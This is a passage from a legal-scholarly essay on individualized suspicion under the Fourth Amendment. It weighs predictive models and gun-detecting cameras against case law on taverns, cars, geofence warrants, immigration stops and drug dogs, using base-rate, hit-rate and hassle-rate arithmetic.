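Berman makes the same comparison with a bus accident in which a blue bus runs a driver off the road. In one version, the evidence against a company is that it owns 80 per cent of the city's blue buses. In the other, an eyewitness names the company, and witnesses in those conditions are right 80 per cent of the time. Both kinds of evidence mislead in one case out of five. But a company wrongly accused by the witness can ask whether it was dark or whether she had her glasses on, while one wrongly accused on the ownership figure can say only that its case is one of the exceptions.

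Berman argues that computer models make matters worse because they find correlations without explaining them. Researchers once examined a program that appeared to tell wolves from dogs successfully, and found that it relied mainly on the snow in the wolf photographs. A defendant who cannot learn that a model works like this cannot argue that its correlation fails in his case. A model also uses only the inputs its designers chose, while an officer can respond to something nobody anticipated. Two models with the same overall accuracy may also disagree about one person. Berman notes that scores from three credit bureaus differed by at least 50 points for 29 per cent of 500,000 consumer credit files. A person might therefore be singled out because the police used one model rather than another.

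One weakness in her argument is the experiment she cites to show that people judge likelihood through stories. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told participants that 85 per cent of a city's cabs were green and 15 per cent blue, and that a witness who was right 80 per cent of the time had identified the cab in an accident as blue. Participants put the chance that the cab was blue at 80 per cent. The correct figure was 41 per cent. The result supports her description of how people reason, but the participants' reasoning was badly wrong. Under a rule that favours evidence with a story attached, police will sometimes rely on worse evidence and stop innocent people as a result.

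Her argument does not count against every machine, either. She separates predictive models from DNA tests, radar guns and drug dogs, which are used to settle questions of fact. The philosopher David Enoch and colleagues have suggested a test for evidence, which they call "sensitive" if it would have been different had the truth been different. The station camera would probably not have sent an alert about the man in the grey coat if he had been carrying only a newspaper. If the alert was wrong, the error needs an explanation, perhaps an umbrella handle or a bad reflection. A forecast based on a car owner's record is not sensitive, because it would have been the same on a day when the trunk was empty.

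This seems a better way to classify police technology than Berman's appeal to narratives, because it distinguishes detectors from forecasts without requiring us to decide whether a program can tell a story. The distinction is still imperfect. A forecast that used this morning's journey might change depending on whether the car was carrying drugs, and a sensitive detector can still produce a great many false alarms.

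### Pit bulls and random numbers

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer thinks the search for a special kind of individual evidence is hopeless. His example is a town that bans pit bulls because the breed attacks people more often than others do. An owner protests that his dog is gentle, and that the town should act only against dogs that have shown they are dangerous, for example by biting someone. Schauer replies that "dogs that have bitten someone" is also a generalization. Some of those dogs were defending their owners and will never bite again, while other dogs have yet to bite for the first time. Adding detail narrows the generalization, but it remains a generalization even when only one dog fits it.

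The evidence that courts accept without hesitation also rests on generalizations. The smell at the door counts because rooms that smell of marijuana usually contain some, and an eyewitness counts because people are usually right about what they saw. If Schauer is correct, judges should ask whether the generalization is accurate and whether its benefits justify its harms, instead of whether the evidence is individual. Bambauer makes this weighing more explicit by comparing the hit rate of a type of search with its "hassle" rate, the burden it puts on innocent people. She would allow the dormitory search if the benefits were greater. One benefit she counts is that the police would then enforce minor drug laws against students at elite universities, who usually escape them.

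Berman replies that a ban on pit bulls concerns what a dog is, while a ban on dogs that bite concerns what a dog has done. Schauer calls this a difference of degree. Berman thinks it is more than that, but she concedes that calling evidence individualized is "more legal conclusion than factual description". Schauer therefore seems to be right about the logic. That doesn't settle the legal question, because the law can have good reasons to accept some generalizations and refuse others that are equally accurate. One reason is that people can usually avoid a stop based on conduct by behaving differently, but they cannot avoid one based on their age or ancestry.

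Bernard Harcourt and Tracey Meares, two law professors who wrote on randomization and the Fourth Amendment in 2011, are more worried about who chooses. Suppose the police have ten cars, each with a 35 per cent chance of containing contraband, and time to search only one. At present an officer picks the car, and bias can affect the choice. Harcourt and Meares would have the police first identify everyone for whom there is enough suspicion and then draw lots. They admit that courts would now call this arbitrary, but think it less arbitrary than the officer's preference. Checking everybody goes further, since nobody is singled out. American law already permits some such checks. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld brief sobriety checkpoints in 1990, but in 2000 it struck down an Indianapolis roadblock whose main purpose was to find drugs.

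Berman points out that each of the ten cars entered the draw because of something known about it. The lottery therefore leaves much of the individualized-suspicion requirement in place and mainly removes the officer's freedom to choose. That could matter for alerts if, for example, a city's cameras flag forty people in an evening and the police can reach only five. Somebody has to decide which five, and a program could easily choose at random.

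Each of these writers has to reject something that most lawyers believe. Berman must reject the idea that equally probable guilt justifies equal treatment. Under her view, police could not search a car with an 80 per cent chance of containing drugs but could search because of a smell that might be right half the time, so more innocent people would have their belongings searched for every offender found.

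Schauer must reject the idea that a person has a right to be judged by his own acts. Berman describes a block where nine out of ten men are selling drugs, and says that this alone would not justify stopping any of them. Schauer can object to stopping the tenth man, who is not selling, only if the harm is too great. Harcourt and Meares must also reject a detained driver's claim to be told why the police chose him and not the next driver.

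### Taverns, cars and registered owners

The courts have not adopted any of these theories. In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), police had a warrant to search a tavern and its bartender for heroin. They also patted down the customers and found heroin on one, Ventura Ybarra. The U.S. Supreme Court held the search unlawful. Officers knew nothing about Ybarra except that he was in a bar where someone was probably selling drugs, and being near suspected people does not by itself give probable cause to search a person.

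*Maryland v. Pringle* (2003) went the other way. An officer stopped a car for speeding in the early hours of the morning and, with the driver's consent, searched it. He found $763 in the glove compartment and five bags of cocaine behind the back armrest. None of the three men in the car would say whose it was, so he arrested all three. Joseph Pringle, the front-seat passenger, later confessed. A unanimous Court upheld his arrest, reasoning that any or all of the men could have known about the cocaine and controlled it. People in a small car, unlike customers in a public tavern, are often engaged in a common enterprise, an idea the justices used again in *R.W.*

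Before Pringle confessed, nothing separated him from the other two men, and all he had done was sit in the car. So the Court sometimes accepts suspicion that falls on everyone in a group. In Pringle's case, the group was very small, its members had chosen to be together, and the police had already found the crime. Only the last of these is true of the imagined murder in the yard of a bar, and none is true of Kerr's dormitory.

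The reasoning in *Kansas v. Glover* (2020) is closer to what a machine does. A sheriff's deputy, Mark Mehrer, ran the number plate of a pickup truck and learned that Kansas had revoked the driving licence of its registered owner, Charles Glover. Mehrer had seen no traffic offence and did not look to see who was driving. He assumed, correctly, that it was Glover, and stopped the truck. Eight justices upheld the stop. Justice Thomas wrote that an owner often drives his own vehicle, and that people who lose their licences often go on driving. The inference would fail if the officer saw contrary evidence, such as a driver in her twenties when the owner was a man in his sixties.

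Justice Kagan agreed, in an opinion joined by Justice Ginsburg, but gave a narrower reason. Kansas mostly revokes licences for serious or repeated driving offences, so Glover had already shown he was willing to break driving laws. She would probably have decided differently if the state had merely suspended his licence, which it can do for unpaid fines. She also suggested that a defendant could use the officer's own record of successful and unsuccessful stops to challenge the inference.

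Justice Sotomayor dissented alone. Mehrer had not testified that his training or experience supported the assumption, so the majority had relied instead on its own common sense. She warned that this could allow stops based only on a demographic profile. The majority answered in a footnote that the Fourth Amendment still requires individualized suspicion about a particular citizen, which a profile would not provide.

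Mehrer reasoned in two steps. He knew that Glover had lost his licence, which was a fact about Glover and the result of his own conduct. He then inferred that Glover was driving from a generalization about owners and their trucks. *Glover* suggests that one step may be entirely general if the other concerns the individual. Berman's car might meet that condition if the model relied on its owner's drug convictions. Even then the comparison would be imperfect, because Glover committed an offence by driving, while driving is not an offence for a man with old convictions.

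### Shared traits in Los Angeles

In June 2025, armed and masked immigration agents began raiding car washes, farms, parks and bus stops in and around Los Angeles. The next month, a federal judge, Maame Frimpong, temporarily barred stops based only on a person's apparent race or ethnicity, use of Spanish or accented English, presence at a place of that kind, or type of work, alone or in combination. The Supreme Court suspended her order in *Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo* (2025) and, as SCOTUSblog noted, did not explain why.

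Only Justice Kavanaugh gave reasons for the suspension. He wrote that about two million of the region's twenty million people are in the country illegally, and that many of them gather in certain places to find work, take jobs that do not require paperwork, come from Mexico or Central America and speak little English. He thought these circumstances together could amount to reasonable suspicion. Ethnicity could not be enough alone, but it could be a relevant factor under a 1975 precedent. He also thought the people suing probably had no right to seek such a broad order, so other justices may have voted for the suspension without taking a view on individualized suspicion.

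Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Justice Jackson, relied on an earlier ruling that facts are not enough for suspicion if they describe "a very large category of presumably innocent" people. Nearly 47 per cent of the district's population is Latino, and more than 37 per cent of people in Los Angeles County speak Spanish at home. She also quoted Kagan, who wrote in *Glover* that aggregate statistics "cannot substitute for the individualized suspicion that the Fourth Amendment requires".

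Combining the figures in the two opinions shows that even if all two million people were Latino, nearly four out of five Latino residents would be in the country lawfully. The proportion is presumably lower among Spanish-speaking day labourers at a car wash, but nobody told the Court what it was. Sotomayor's objection would remain even if someone had, because she was concerned with how many innocent people share the traits. A group with a high enough rate of unlawful presence to arouse suspicion can still include an enormous number of innocent people. Using a program to score the same four traits would give an agent no new information about the man at the car wash.

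In October 2026, Frimpong issued a new injunction. The US District Court for the Central District of California's *Amended Order Granting in Part Stop/Arrest Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) found that the plaintiffs would probably be able to prove a policy of stopping people because they looked Latino, or Latino and working class. One agent testified that his team learned of a location from a colleague's friend, who knew that there was a "high probability of aliens there". This tip was about a place, the kind of information that was insufficient in *Ybarra*.

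The injunction quoted in MyNewsLA's *Federal Judge Grants Injunction Against DHS from Conducting Stops without Suspicion* (2026) bars agents from relying solely on the fact that someone appears Latino and poor or working class, even when the agents are looking for a particular person said to match that description. Outside immigration enforcement too, a description that fits thousands of people is not individualized just because it describes one named suspect. The order does not finally decide whether the policy exists, and it may not last. *For Central Valley farmworkers, a court order brought calm* (Bennett and Barajas, 2026) reported that another order, restricting warrantless immigration arrests elsewhere in California, was on hold that September.

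### Everyone near the credit union

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witnesses saw him and cameras recorded him walking there from a nearby church while talking on a phone. Police obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones that were inside a given area at a given time. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* describes how the warrant was carried out. Google first supplied location data, without names, for the 19 devices that had been within 150 metres of the credit union in the half-hour before or after the robbery. Officers compared the devices' movements with what they knew about the robber and chose nine. Google then sent location data for those nine over a longer period, including places outside the area. The officers narrowed the list to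 three and received the names, including Okello Chatrie's.

In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the police conducted a search when they obtained Chatrie's location history. It left the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was specific enough and supported by probable cause at each step. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have immediately ruled the search unlawful, because no judge supervised how the search was narrowed and too much was left to Google and the police. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) concludes that nobody yet knows whether a geofence warrant can be valid.

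The obvious problem under *Ybarra* is that, if the robber acted alone and his phone was among the 19, at least 18 of the devices belonged to people whose only link to the robbery was having been nearby. A prosecutor can answer that a warrant to search a place requires only good reason to expect evidence there, not suspicion of everyone with belongings there. On that view, Google's database is like the tavern in Aurora, which the police were entitled to search. Chatrie's lawyers can reply that each person's record is more like a customer's pocket. They have some support in the ruling, because the justices compared location history to emails and photographs, which a user reasonably regards as his own even when Google stores them.

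The police eventually had evidence about Chatrie in particular. His phone entered the area ten minutes before the robbery and went to a residential neighbourhood straight after. But they knew this only because they had already looked through his movements and those of other people. *Terry* requires the grounds for an intrusion to exist when it begins, so the Fourth Circuit will have to say what the police knew about each of the 19 before Google sent the first list.

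## How likely guilt must be, and how machines are scored

An officer who stopped one of the 19 phone owners in Midlothian at random would have had at best about a 5 per cent chance of stopping the robber. American judges will not say whether 5 per cent, or even 20 per cent, is enough for a brief stop. But once someone has counted a machine's errors, a judge needs a threshold to decide whether there are too many.

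### The numbers judges have in mind

In *Maryland v. Pringle*, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that nobody can define probable cause precisely or turn it into a percentage, because the standard is about probabilities and every circumstance of a case can matter. Kerr (2011), in *Why Courts Should Not Quantify Probable Cause*, objects that this explains nothing, since a standard that deals with probabilities could be expressed as a number. He still thinks courts should not quantify probable cause, but for a different reason.

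The justices have hinted only at an upper limit for reasonable suspicion. They have said that probable cause, the higher standard, requires a "fair probability", and in 1983 Justice Rehnquist added that this need not mean more likely than not. Only three other justices joined his opinion, but many lower courts repeat the remark as settled law. Reasonable suspicion must therefore be well below 51 per cent, but no decision establishes how far below.

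Individual judges do have figures in mind, but the figures vary widely. *Quantifying Criminal Procedure* (Simmons 2016) describes a survey of 166 federal judges, published in 1982, whose answers averaged 44.5 per cent for probable cause and 30.8 per cent for reasonable suspicion. For reasonable suspicion, 15 per cent of the judges chose 10 per cent, 30 per cent chose 30 per cent, and 14 per cent chose 50 per cent. An alert with a 20 per cent chance of being right would have met the threshold of little more than a third of the judges. Many other judges refused to answer, saying that percentages were misleading.

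Judges almost never put such a figure in an opinion. One exception is a concurrence by appeals judge Danny Boggs, which the blog post *Judge Boggs and Probable Cause* interprets as putting probable cause at around 5 to 10 per cent. Most judges in the survey wanted a higher probability than that even for a stop.

### For and against a fixed figure

Kerr's objection is that judges see only part of an investigation. When police apply for a warrant, they tell the judge which of their methods produced evidence. They usually leave out the methods that produced nothing, and they never mention the ones they chose not to try. Kerr returns to his dormitory, where 60 per cent of the rooms contain marijuana. Suppose an undercover team has already linked half of the rooms to drugs, and 90 per cent of those rooms do contain some. For the overall figure to be 60 per cent, only 30 per cent of the other rooms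 can contain any. If the police ask to search one of those other rooms and mention only the study, the judge will think the chance is twice what it is. Had the team linked 60 per cent of the rooms to drugs, the figure for the rest would be 15 per cent. (Kerr's draft says 10, apparently through a slip in multiplication.)

Kerr argues that today's vague standard lets a judge act on her sense that something is missing from a warrant application. If the Supreme Court fixed probable cause at, say, 47 per cent, she would see that a stated likelihood of 60 per cent was higher and sign the warrant. Psychologists call this pull towards the first available number anchoring. For example, people give higher estimates of San Francisco's average temperature after being asked whether it is above or below 558 degrees.

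The same thing could happen with alerts. A prosecutor might show a judge the camera's score for the man in the grey coat without mentioning that he had just walked past five other cameras running the same software and none had flagged him. The judge might also give the score too much weight. A score of 0.93 may be only the program's internal measure of how closely a shape resembles a gun, but it is easy to misread as a 93 per cent chance that there is one.

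Simmons, a law professor at Ohio State University, replies that Kerr has merely restated the requirement of individualized suspicion. That doesn't quite answer Kerr, because the undercover team's results change the probability itself. A better reply is that the judge should demand the missing facts. She won't learn about the other five cameras from her unease, but she would if a rule required the police to disclose them. A judge reviewing a stop, unlike one considering a warrant application, also usually hears from a defence lawyer who can ask about missing facts.

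Simmons wants numbers because he thinks statistical predictions are more accurate than officers' judgments, and judges cannot use a prediction of 40 per cent without knowing what figure the law requires. A number would also let people check the police. If officers find contraband in 32 per cent of the cars they search on probable cause, nobody can now say whether they are obeying the law. Erica Goldberg, another law professor, similarly argues that the error rates of drug dogs, face recognition and DNA matching can be measured, but judges cannot say which rates are too high because the legal standard is vague.

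Simmons lists three obstacles:

1. A program may use race, or something that stands in for it, or learn from records of biased policing.
2. It may rely only on a person's group or background. He would design the software so that it could never report reasonable suspicion unless the suspect's own actions counted significantly towards the result.
3. The courts have not set a number.

He suggests finding the number by working backwards from the searches and stops that courts have approved. Police searching cars on probable cause found contraband 35 per cent of the time in San Antonio, 38 per cent in Florida and 52.5 per cent in Maryland. He has less data on stops. An earlier New York figure was 21 per cent, and the rate in *Floyd* was 12 per cent, which he infers the judge considered too low.

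These figures are averages, but the law requires a minimum level of suspicion for each stop. A force that averages 21 per cent may be making some stops where the chance is 60 per cent and others where it is 1 per cent. An arrest is also a poor test of the original suspicion, because an officer who stops a man on suspicion of carrying a gun may arrest him for drugs.

A single figure might not suit every case. Most people would accept a stop on weaker evidence if the suspect might be holding a kidnapped child than if he might be holding a marijuana cigarette. Courts have generally insisted on one standard for all crimes, though the appeals judge Richard Posner wrote that in emergencies probable cause should depend partly on how serious the crime is. If he is right, reasonable suspicion depends on what is at stake as well as on probability.

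### A camera that is 99.5 per cent accurate

Suppose 100,000 people walk past the station camera in a day, and 10 of them are carrying illegal guns. The base rate, or how common the offence is among the people scanned, is 1 in 10,000. The system flags 95 per cent of the carriers. Its false alarm rate, the share of innocent people it flags, is 0.5 per cent. On average, it therefore flags 9.5 carriers and about 500 of the other 99,990 people. The hit rate, the share of alerts that are right, is 9.5 out of 509.5, or just under 2 per cent.

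The hit rate changes a great deal if the system makes fewer false alarms or if more people carry guns:

| Carriers among 100,000 people | False alarm rate | Carriers flagged | Innocent people flagged | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 9.5 | 500 | 1.9% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 950 | 495 | 66% |

A vendor could truthfully call the camera in the first row 99.5 per cent accurate, because it classifies about 99,500 of the 100,000 people correctly. The camera in the third row is also 99.5 per cent accurate, but its alerts are right 35 times as often. A broken camera that never sent an alert would score higher on accuracy than the first one, at 99.99 per cent.

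The vendor might instead quote a hit rate from its own tests. If half of 10,000 test pictures show guns, the same camera will flag 4,750 of those and 25 of the others, so more than 99 per cent of its alerts will be right. These figures are all accurate, but the officer needs to know how likely it is that this man, flagged here, has an illegal gun. That depends on how many people in this station carry illegal guns, which the vendor cannot know. The police can find out roughly how often the alerts are right by recording what happens after each one. Kagan's suggestion in *Glover* that defendants could use an officer's record of successful stops would work at least as well for a camera.

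Ball (2018) argues in *The Plausible and the Possible* that judges make a similar mistake about human observations. They ask whether a guilty person would be likely to behave as the suspect did, when they should ask how likely someone behaving that way is to be guilty. In Ball's example, 99 per cent of people with a concealed gun show a certain kind of bulge in their clothes, as do 10 per cent of everyone else. If 1 per cent of people carry concealed guns, only 9.1 per cent of people with the bulge have a gun. Ball thinks *Arvizu* shows the same error. The children's strange waving was consistent with smuggling, but Ball notes that most parents know children in a minivan do all kinds of bizarre things. This criticism is a little harsh because the decision relied on many facts together, though Rehnquist did not estimate how many innocent families on that road would have matched all of them.

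Even the alert in the first row has some value, because it raises the chance that the man it flags has an illegal gun from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 54. If the officer then sees him do something that carriers do ten times as often as other people, such as keeping one forearm pressed to his waistband, the chance rises to about 16 per cent. But she must have noticed something new. If the camera flagged him because of a bulge, she can't count the same bulge again as further evidence.

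Simmons also warns against double counting, but his example contains a different error. He imagines a modern McFadden whose software gives Terry a 5 per cent chance of carrying an illegal weapon. The detective estimates that 90 per cent of people planning a robbery would pace and confer as Terry did, and that there is a 10 per cent chance that Terry is not planning one. Simmons puts these figures into Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, and gets 32.1 per cent.

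The correct input to the theorem is the share of innocent people who would behave like Terry. If the detective already knew that there was only a 10 per cent chance that Terry was innocent, he would not need the theorem. If 1 per cent of innocent people behaved that way, the probability of guilt would be 83 per cent. Kerr has some reason to worry about judges, since even a scholar who favours numbers made this mistake.

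### How often New York officers were right

A hit rate of 2 per cent looks less poor when compared with what human officers achieve. Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016), in *Precinct or Prejudice?*, studied the 760,502 stops between 2008 and 2012 in which New York officers suspected someone of illegally possessing a weapon. They chose these stops because the records show whether the police found a weapon. After each stop, the officer filled in a form giving the time and place, the person's race, sex, age and build, and the reasons for the stop, such as "furtive movements" or a "suspicious bulge".

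The researchers fitted a statistical model to 301,513 of the stops, from 2009 and 2010. They used only information that an officer could have had before the stop, along with how often nearby weapon stops had found a weapon the year before. They then used the model to estimate the chance of finding a weapon in each of 288,158 stops from 2011 and 2012. When they compared a stop that had produced a weapon with one that had not, the estimate was higher for the first 83 per cent of the time.

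Officers found a weapon in 3 per cent of the later stops. In 43 per cent of those stops, the chance of finding one had been below 1 per cent beforehand. Most of the weapons were knives and only about a tenth were guns, or roughly one gun for every 330 stops. In the hypothetical example, the first camera finds one gun for every 54 alerts. The comparison is rough because the officers were also looking for knives, but it shows that a poor detector might still be right more often than the police were.

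The officers also seem to have stopped Black and Hispanic people on weaker evidence. They found weapons on 11 per cent of the white people they stopped, 3.6 per cent of the Hispanic people and 2.5 per cent of the Black people. Much of the gap came from where the stops took place, because officers needed less evidence to stop anyone in high-crime areas, especially in public housing. But when the researchers had the model treat the Black people as white and left everything else unchanged, the share expected to have weapons rose from 2.5 to 3.8 per cent.

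An expert in *Floyd* sorted New York's stops by the reasons officers gave on the forms. The expert treated "furtive movements" alone as inadequate, but accepted it in combination with "high crime area", and classed only about 5 per cent of all stops as unjustified, which Scheindlin thought too low. Officers can evidently give reasons that sound sufficient even when they almost never find anything.

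The forms are imperfect evidence because officers fill them in afterwards, may fall back on stock phrases, and do not record every stop. An officer may also have seen something that the form had no box for. That could justify an individual stop but not the low-rated stops as a group, because the model's estimates closely matched how often police found weapons.

Goel and colleagues also found that the 6 per cent of stops the model rated most likely to turn up a weapon accounted for half of the weapons found. The hit rate in that group was therefore about 25 per cent, close to the surveyed judges' average figure for reasonable suspicion. Because the model learned only from people whom officers had already chosen to stop, the researchers do not propose using it to pick people out of a crowd. An officer would first decide that someone was worth stopping, and would go ahead only if the model's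 estimate was high enough.

### Counting the innocent people

A hit rate does not show how many innocent people the police disturb. *Hassle* (Bambauer, 2015) defines the hassle rate as the number of innocent people whom police stop or search, divided by the number of innocent people in the population. If police stop everyone the camera flags, the hassle rate equals the false alarm rate.

She illustrates the difference by imagining that police in Boston use a profile that is right one time in three. On her figures, the city has 403 murders a year and about 640,000 residents. Even if the profile caught every murderer, police would wrongly stop only 806 people, or 0.13 per cent of the innocent population. But Boston has roughly 90,000 thefts a year. A profile that caught every thief with the same hit rate would lead to 180,000 stops of innocent people, and she puts the average Bostonian's chance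 of being in one at 28 per cent.

Bambauer thinks this explains why courts insist on individualized suspicion. A detective who watches a street corner or waits for a tip can stop only a limited number of people, whereas software can flag suspects all over a city with almost no effort. Like Harcourt and Meares, she favours random selection, so police could use an accurate program but act on only a random sample of its alerts. Slobogin (2016), in *The Definition of Suspicion in an Era of Modern Policing*, applies her idea to the Harvard dormitories. In his example, the police give the judge a list of ten randomly chosen rooms and promise to search no others because of the study. On average, they will search four innocent students' rooms instead of thousands. He reports that Bambauer would approve the warrant.

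Small false alarm rates add up when people pass a machine every day. A commuter who walks past the first camera twice a day, 250 days a year, can expect two or three false alerts a year. At the lower rate, she can expect one every twenty years. The errors may also fall unevenly. If the software mistakes a man's insulin pump for a gun, it may flag him every morning. Bambauer's basic formula does not account for repeated stops, though she says they do much more harm and a better measure would give them extra weight.

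The hassle rate also depends on whom one counts. In 1997 and 1998 a New York police unit stopped 45,000 people and arrested 9,500. The other 35,500 made up less than half of one per cent of the city's population. But if most of those stops were in a few neighbourhoods, as the later weapon stops were, the rate for young men living there was far higher. A court that wanted to use the hassle rate would have to calculate it for the people within reach of the cameras or patrols.

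Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2023), in *Search and Seizure Budgets*, would directly cap the total number of searches and seizures. Each police department would get a fixed number per period and could ask for more if it showed a real need. The allowance might rise automatically with the crime rate, and a department could save unused stops for later or borrow against the next period. The two law professors argue that the suspicion requirement no longer restrains police enough by itself, because legislatures have criminalized so much everyday conduct that officers can easily find grounds to stop people, and because surveillance technology keeps expanding.

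A cap on stops would give police a reason to avoid false alarms. If the police at the station could make only twenty stops a day, they would have good reason to reject a camera that flagged 500 innocent people. But a cap does not determine who gets stopped, and a department could make all its permitted stops on one housing estate. The cap would therefore have to apply alongside the suspicion requirement.

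### A detector that never errs

These objections don't apply to a perfect detector. Its alerts are always right, so its hit rate is 100 per cent and its hassle rate is zero. In a 1984 dissent, Justice Brennan imagined a device that could instantly detect whether a person was carrying cocaine. If it also worked through walls, he warned, police could drive through a neighbourhood and identify every house with cocaine in it, and under the majority's reasoning the Constitution would not stop them.

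Bambauer (2024) takes up his example in *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment*. A filtered dragnet scans a great deal of data but alerts the police only when someone's data very probably matches a crime, and then shows them only what is relevant to that crime. Her existing examples include DNA matching and automated detection of child sexual abuse images. She thinks such systems can protect privacy better than ordinary police work because they keep many innocent people from becoming suspects.

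She worries about the power that better detection would give officials. American law makes a great many minor acts criminal, punishes them harshly, and lets police and prosecutors choose which to pursue. People put up with this partly because the police detect so little. If the police could detect nearly everything, almost anyone might face prison, and officials would decide whom to spare. The essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* raises a similar concern, that AI in policing will concentrate power in fewer hands. It argues that judges assessing whether such policing is reasonable should consider whether a human takes part in each encounter and whether civilians oversee the program.

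Bambauer would allow filtered dragnets only if police used them evenhandedly, and would allow arrests only for conduct serious enough to deserve imprisonment. Her plan would require judges to review the content of criminal law, which they have mostly left to legislatures, and she admits it is almost embarrassingly ambitious. She doubts that any legislature would reduce crimes and punishments while permitting better detection. But her diagnosis does not depend on that remedy. A city council could require police to run a detector at every station or at none, or to use it only for guns.

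Without a rule of that kind, a police commander could switch on a perfect gun detector at one station and leave it off at the next. Everyone his officers stopped would be guilty. Under *Whren*, his reasons for choosing that station would not make the stops unreasonable, but a defendant who could prove racial discrimination might have a claim under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

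## When an alert counts as evidence: drug dogs and other detectors

Detectors make mistakes, and a judge deciding how much weight to give an alert needs a way to find out how often. American courts have long faced this problem with drug dogs. A trained dog sits, lies down or barks when it smells drugs, but nobody can ask it what it smelled or how sure it was. Courts have also had to decide how much to trust anonymous callers, who could explain themselves but are no longer available to do so. Judges trust dogs much more readily than callers, and a camera alert resembles both in some ways.

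### Aldo and the truck

The leading decision on drug dogs is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Florida v. Harris* (2013). On 24 June 2006 William Wheetley, a sheriff's dog handler in Liberty County, Florida, pulled over Clayton Harris's truck because its licence plate had expired. Harris was shaking and breathing fast, and he had an open can of beer in the cup holder. He refused to let Wheetley search the truck. Wheetley then walked Aldo, a German shepherd trained to find five drugs, around the truck, and Aldo alerted at the driver's door handle. Wheetley searched and found none of the five drugs, but he found 200 loose pseudoephedrine pills, 8,000 matches, hydrochloric acid, antifreeze and iodine crystals, which are ingredients for methamphetamine. Harris admitted that he regularly made the drug at home.

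While Harris was out on bail, Wheetley stopped him again, this time for a broken brake light. Aldo alerted at the same door handle. Wheetley searched the truck a second time and found nothing of interest.

Harris asked the trial judge to suppress the evidence from the first search. Wheetley testified that Aldo had completed a 120-hour course with another handler and obtained a one-year certificate from a private company. He and Aldo had then taken a 40-hour refresher course together, and they trained for four hours a week. Their logs showed that Aldo always found the hidden drugs. Harris's lawyer did not dispute the quality of this training, but she got Wheetley to concede that the certificate had expired the year before the stop. He also conceded that he kept records only of alerts that led to an arrest, so the records could not show how often Aldo was wrong.

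The trial judge refused to suppress the evidence, but the Florida Supreme Court reversed. It held that prosecutors must always produce the dog's training and certification records, an explanation of what those records meant, evidence of the handler's experience, and field records, including any alerts after which police found nothing. Under this rule, an officer who had not kept full field records could never have probable cause based on his dog's alert. The court thought such records might show that a handler was cueing his dog or that the dog could not tell drugs from the smell they leave behind.

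A unanimous U.S. Supreme Court reversed in turn. Justice Kagan called the Florida rule a "strict evidentiary checklist" that conflicted with the totality-of-the-circumstances test. She questioned how a rookie dog could ever pass it. She thought controlled tests were better evidence than field records, because the person running a test knows where the drugs are. A judge may presume that a dog's alert provides probable cause if a genuine organization has certified the dog after testing it in a controlled setting, or if the dog has recently completed a training programme that assessed how well it finds drugs.

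A defendant can rebut the presumption. He may call his own expert, argue that the certifier's standards were lax, or ask how the dog performed in tests and in the field, though field performance may be of limited value as evidence. He may also challenge the particular alert by showing that the officer cued the dog or that the team was working in unfamiliar conditions. The judge then weighs all the evidence. Harris told the justices that Aldo's training might not have included enough blind testing, in which the handler does not know where the drugs are, but this argument came too late because he had never raised it with the trial judge.

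In a comment quoted in the UNC School of Government's *Alert by a Trained or Certified Drug Dog Normally Provides Probable Cause*, Kerr remarked that the Court denied there was any particular test and then created one. The same post notes that nobody appears to regulate or standardize how drug dogs are trained and tested. Kagan reasoned partly that police want accurate dogs because inaccurate ones waste their time. But a dog that alerts too often may be useful to an officer who already wants to search a car.

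### A search, not a stop

*Harris* was about searching a truck, which requires probable cause. A prosecutor could argue that if a certified dog can justify a search, a certified camera can justify a brief stop, which requires less evidence. But Wheetley did not rely on Aldo for either stop, because the plate and the brake light already entitled him to detain Harris.

Police may not detain a driver just so a dog can sniff the car. In *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), as excerpted by the Indiana Office of Court Services, an officer named Struble had written a driver a warning and handed back his documents when he asked to walk his dog around the car. The driver refused, and Struble made him get out and wait for a second officer. The dog alerted seven or eight minutes after the warning, and police found a large bag of methamphetamine. Justice Ginsburg, for the majority, held that a traffic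 stop becomes unlawful once it lasts longer than the traffic matter reasonably requires, unless the officer has separate grounds for suspicion. An officer who works quickly does not get "bonus time" for a drug investigation. Justice Thomas, dissenting, thought the 29-minute stop was reasonable as a whole, and he and Justice Alito both thought Struble had reasonable suspicion anyway.

*Rodriguez* therefore limits how many people a drug dog can check on the road. Police need another reason to stop each car, and they usually have some reason to call the dog. The station camera scans everyone who walks past, so the base rate is far lower and a much larger share of its alerts will be wrong. A rule that presumes a certified dog is reliable could be much too lenient if applied to a certified camera.

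### What the residue argument covers

Kagan discounted apparent errors in the field mainly because many may not be errors. If an officer finds nothing after an alert, the drugs may be too well hidden, or the dog may have smelled drugs that were no longer there. She cited an example from a police-dog manual in which a dog alerts to an empty car five minutes after four skiers smoked marijuana in it and left. According to the manual, the dog "has performed correctly" because it detects odour, and the odour is there. Wheetley similarly explained Aldo's alerts by saying that Harris had probably left traces of methamphetamine on the door handle.

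This defends the dog's accuracy better than it defends the search. A driver whose car smells of a former passenger's marijuana has to stand at the roadside while officers go through his belongings, just as he would if the dog had made a mistake. Kagan answered that an alert still makes it fairly probable that police will find drugs or other evidence of a drug crime. But a test with hidden drugs and clean rooms cannot establish that, because it does not measure how many cars on the road carry only the smell. Field records come closer to establishing it because, although they may overstate the dog's errors, they give a minimum figure for how often its alerts lead to evidence.

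The explanation is also very hard to disprove. Nobody appears to have tested Harris's door handle, and a handler can give the same account of any fruitless search. The explanation applies to other detectors to different degrees. A gunshot may leave nothing for officers to find, which makes it harder to interpret the New York City Comptroller's finding, reported by Salon (2026) and disputed by the vendor, that only 8 to 20 per cent of sampled gunshot-sensor alerts matched real shootings. The explanation does not apply when a gun-detecting camera flags an umbrella handle, because there was no gun to detect.

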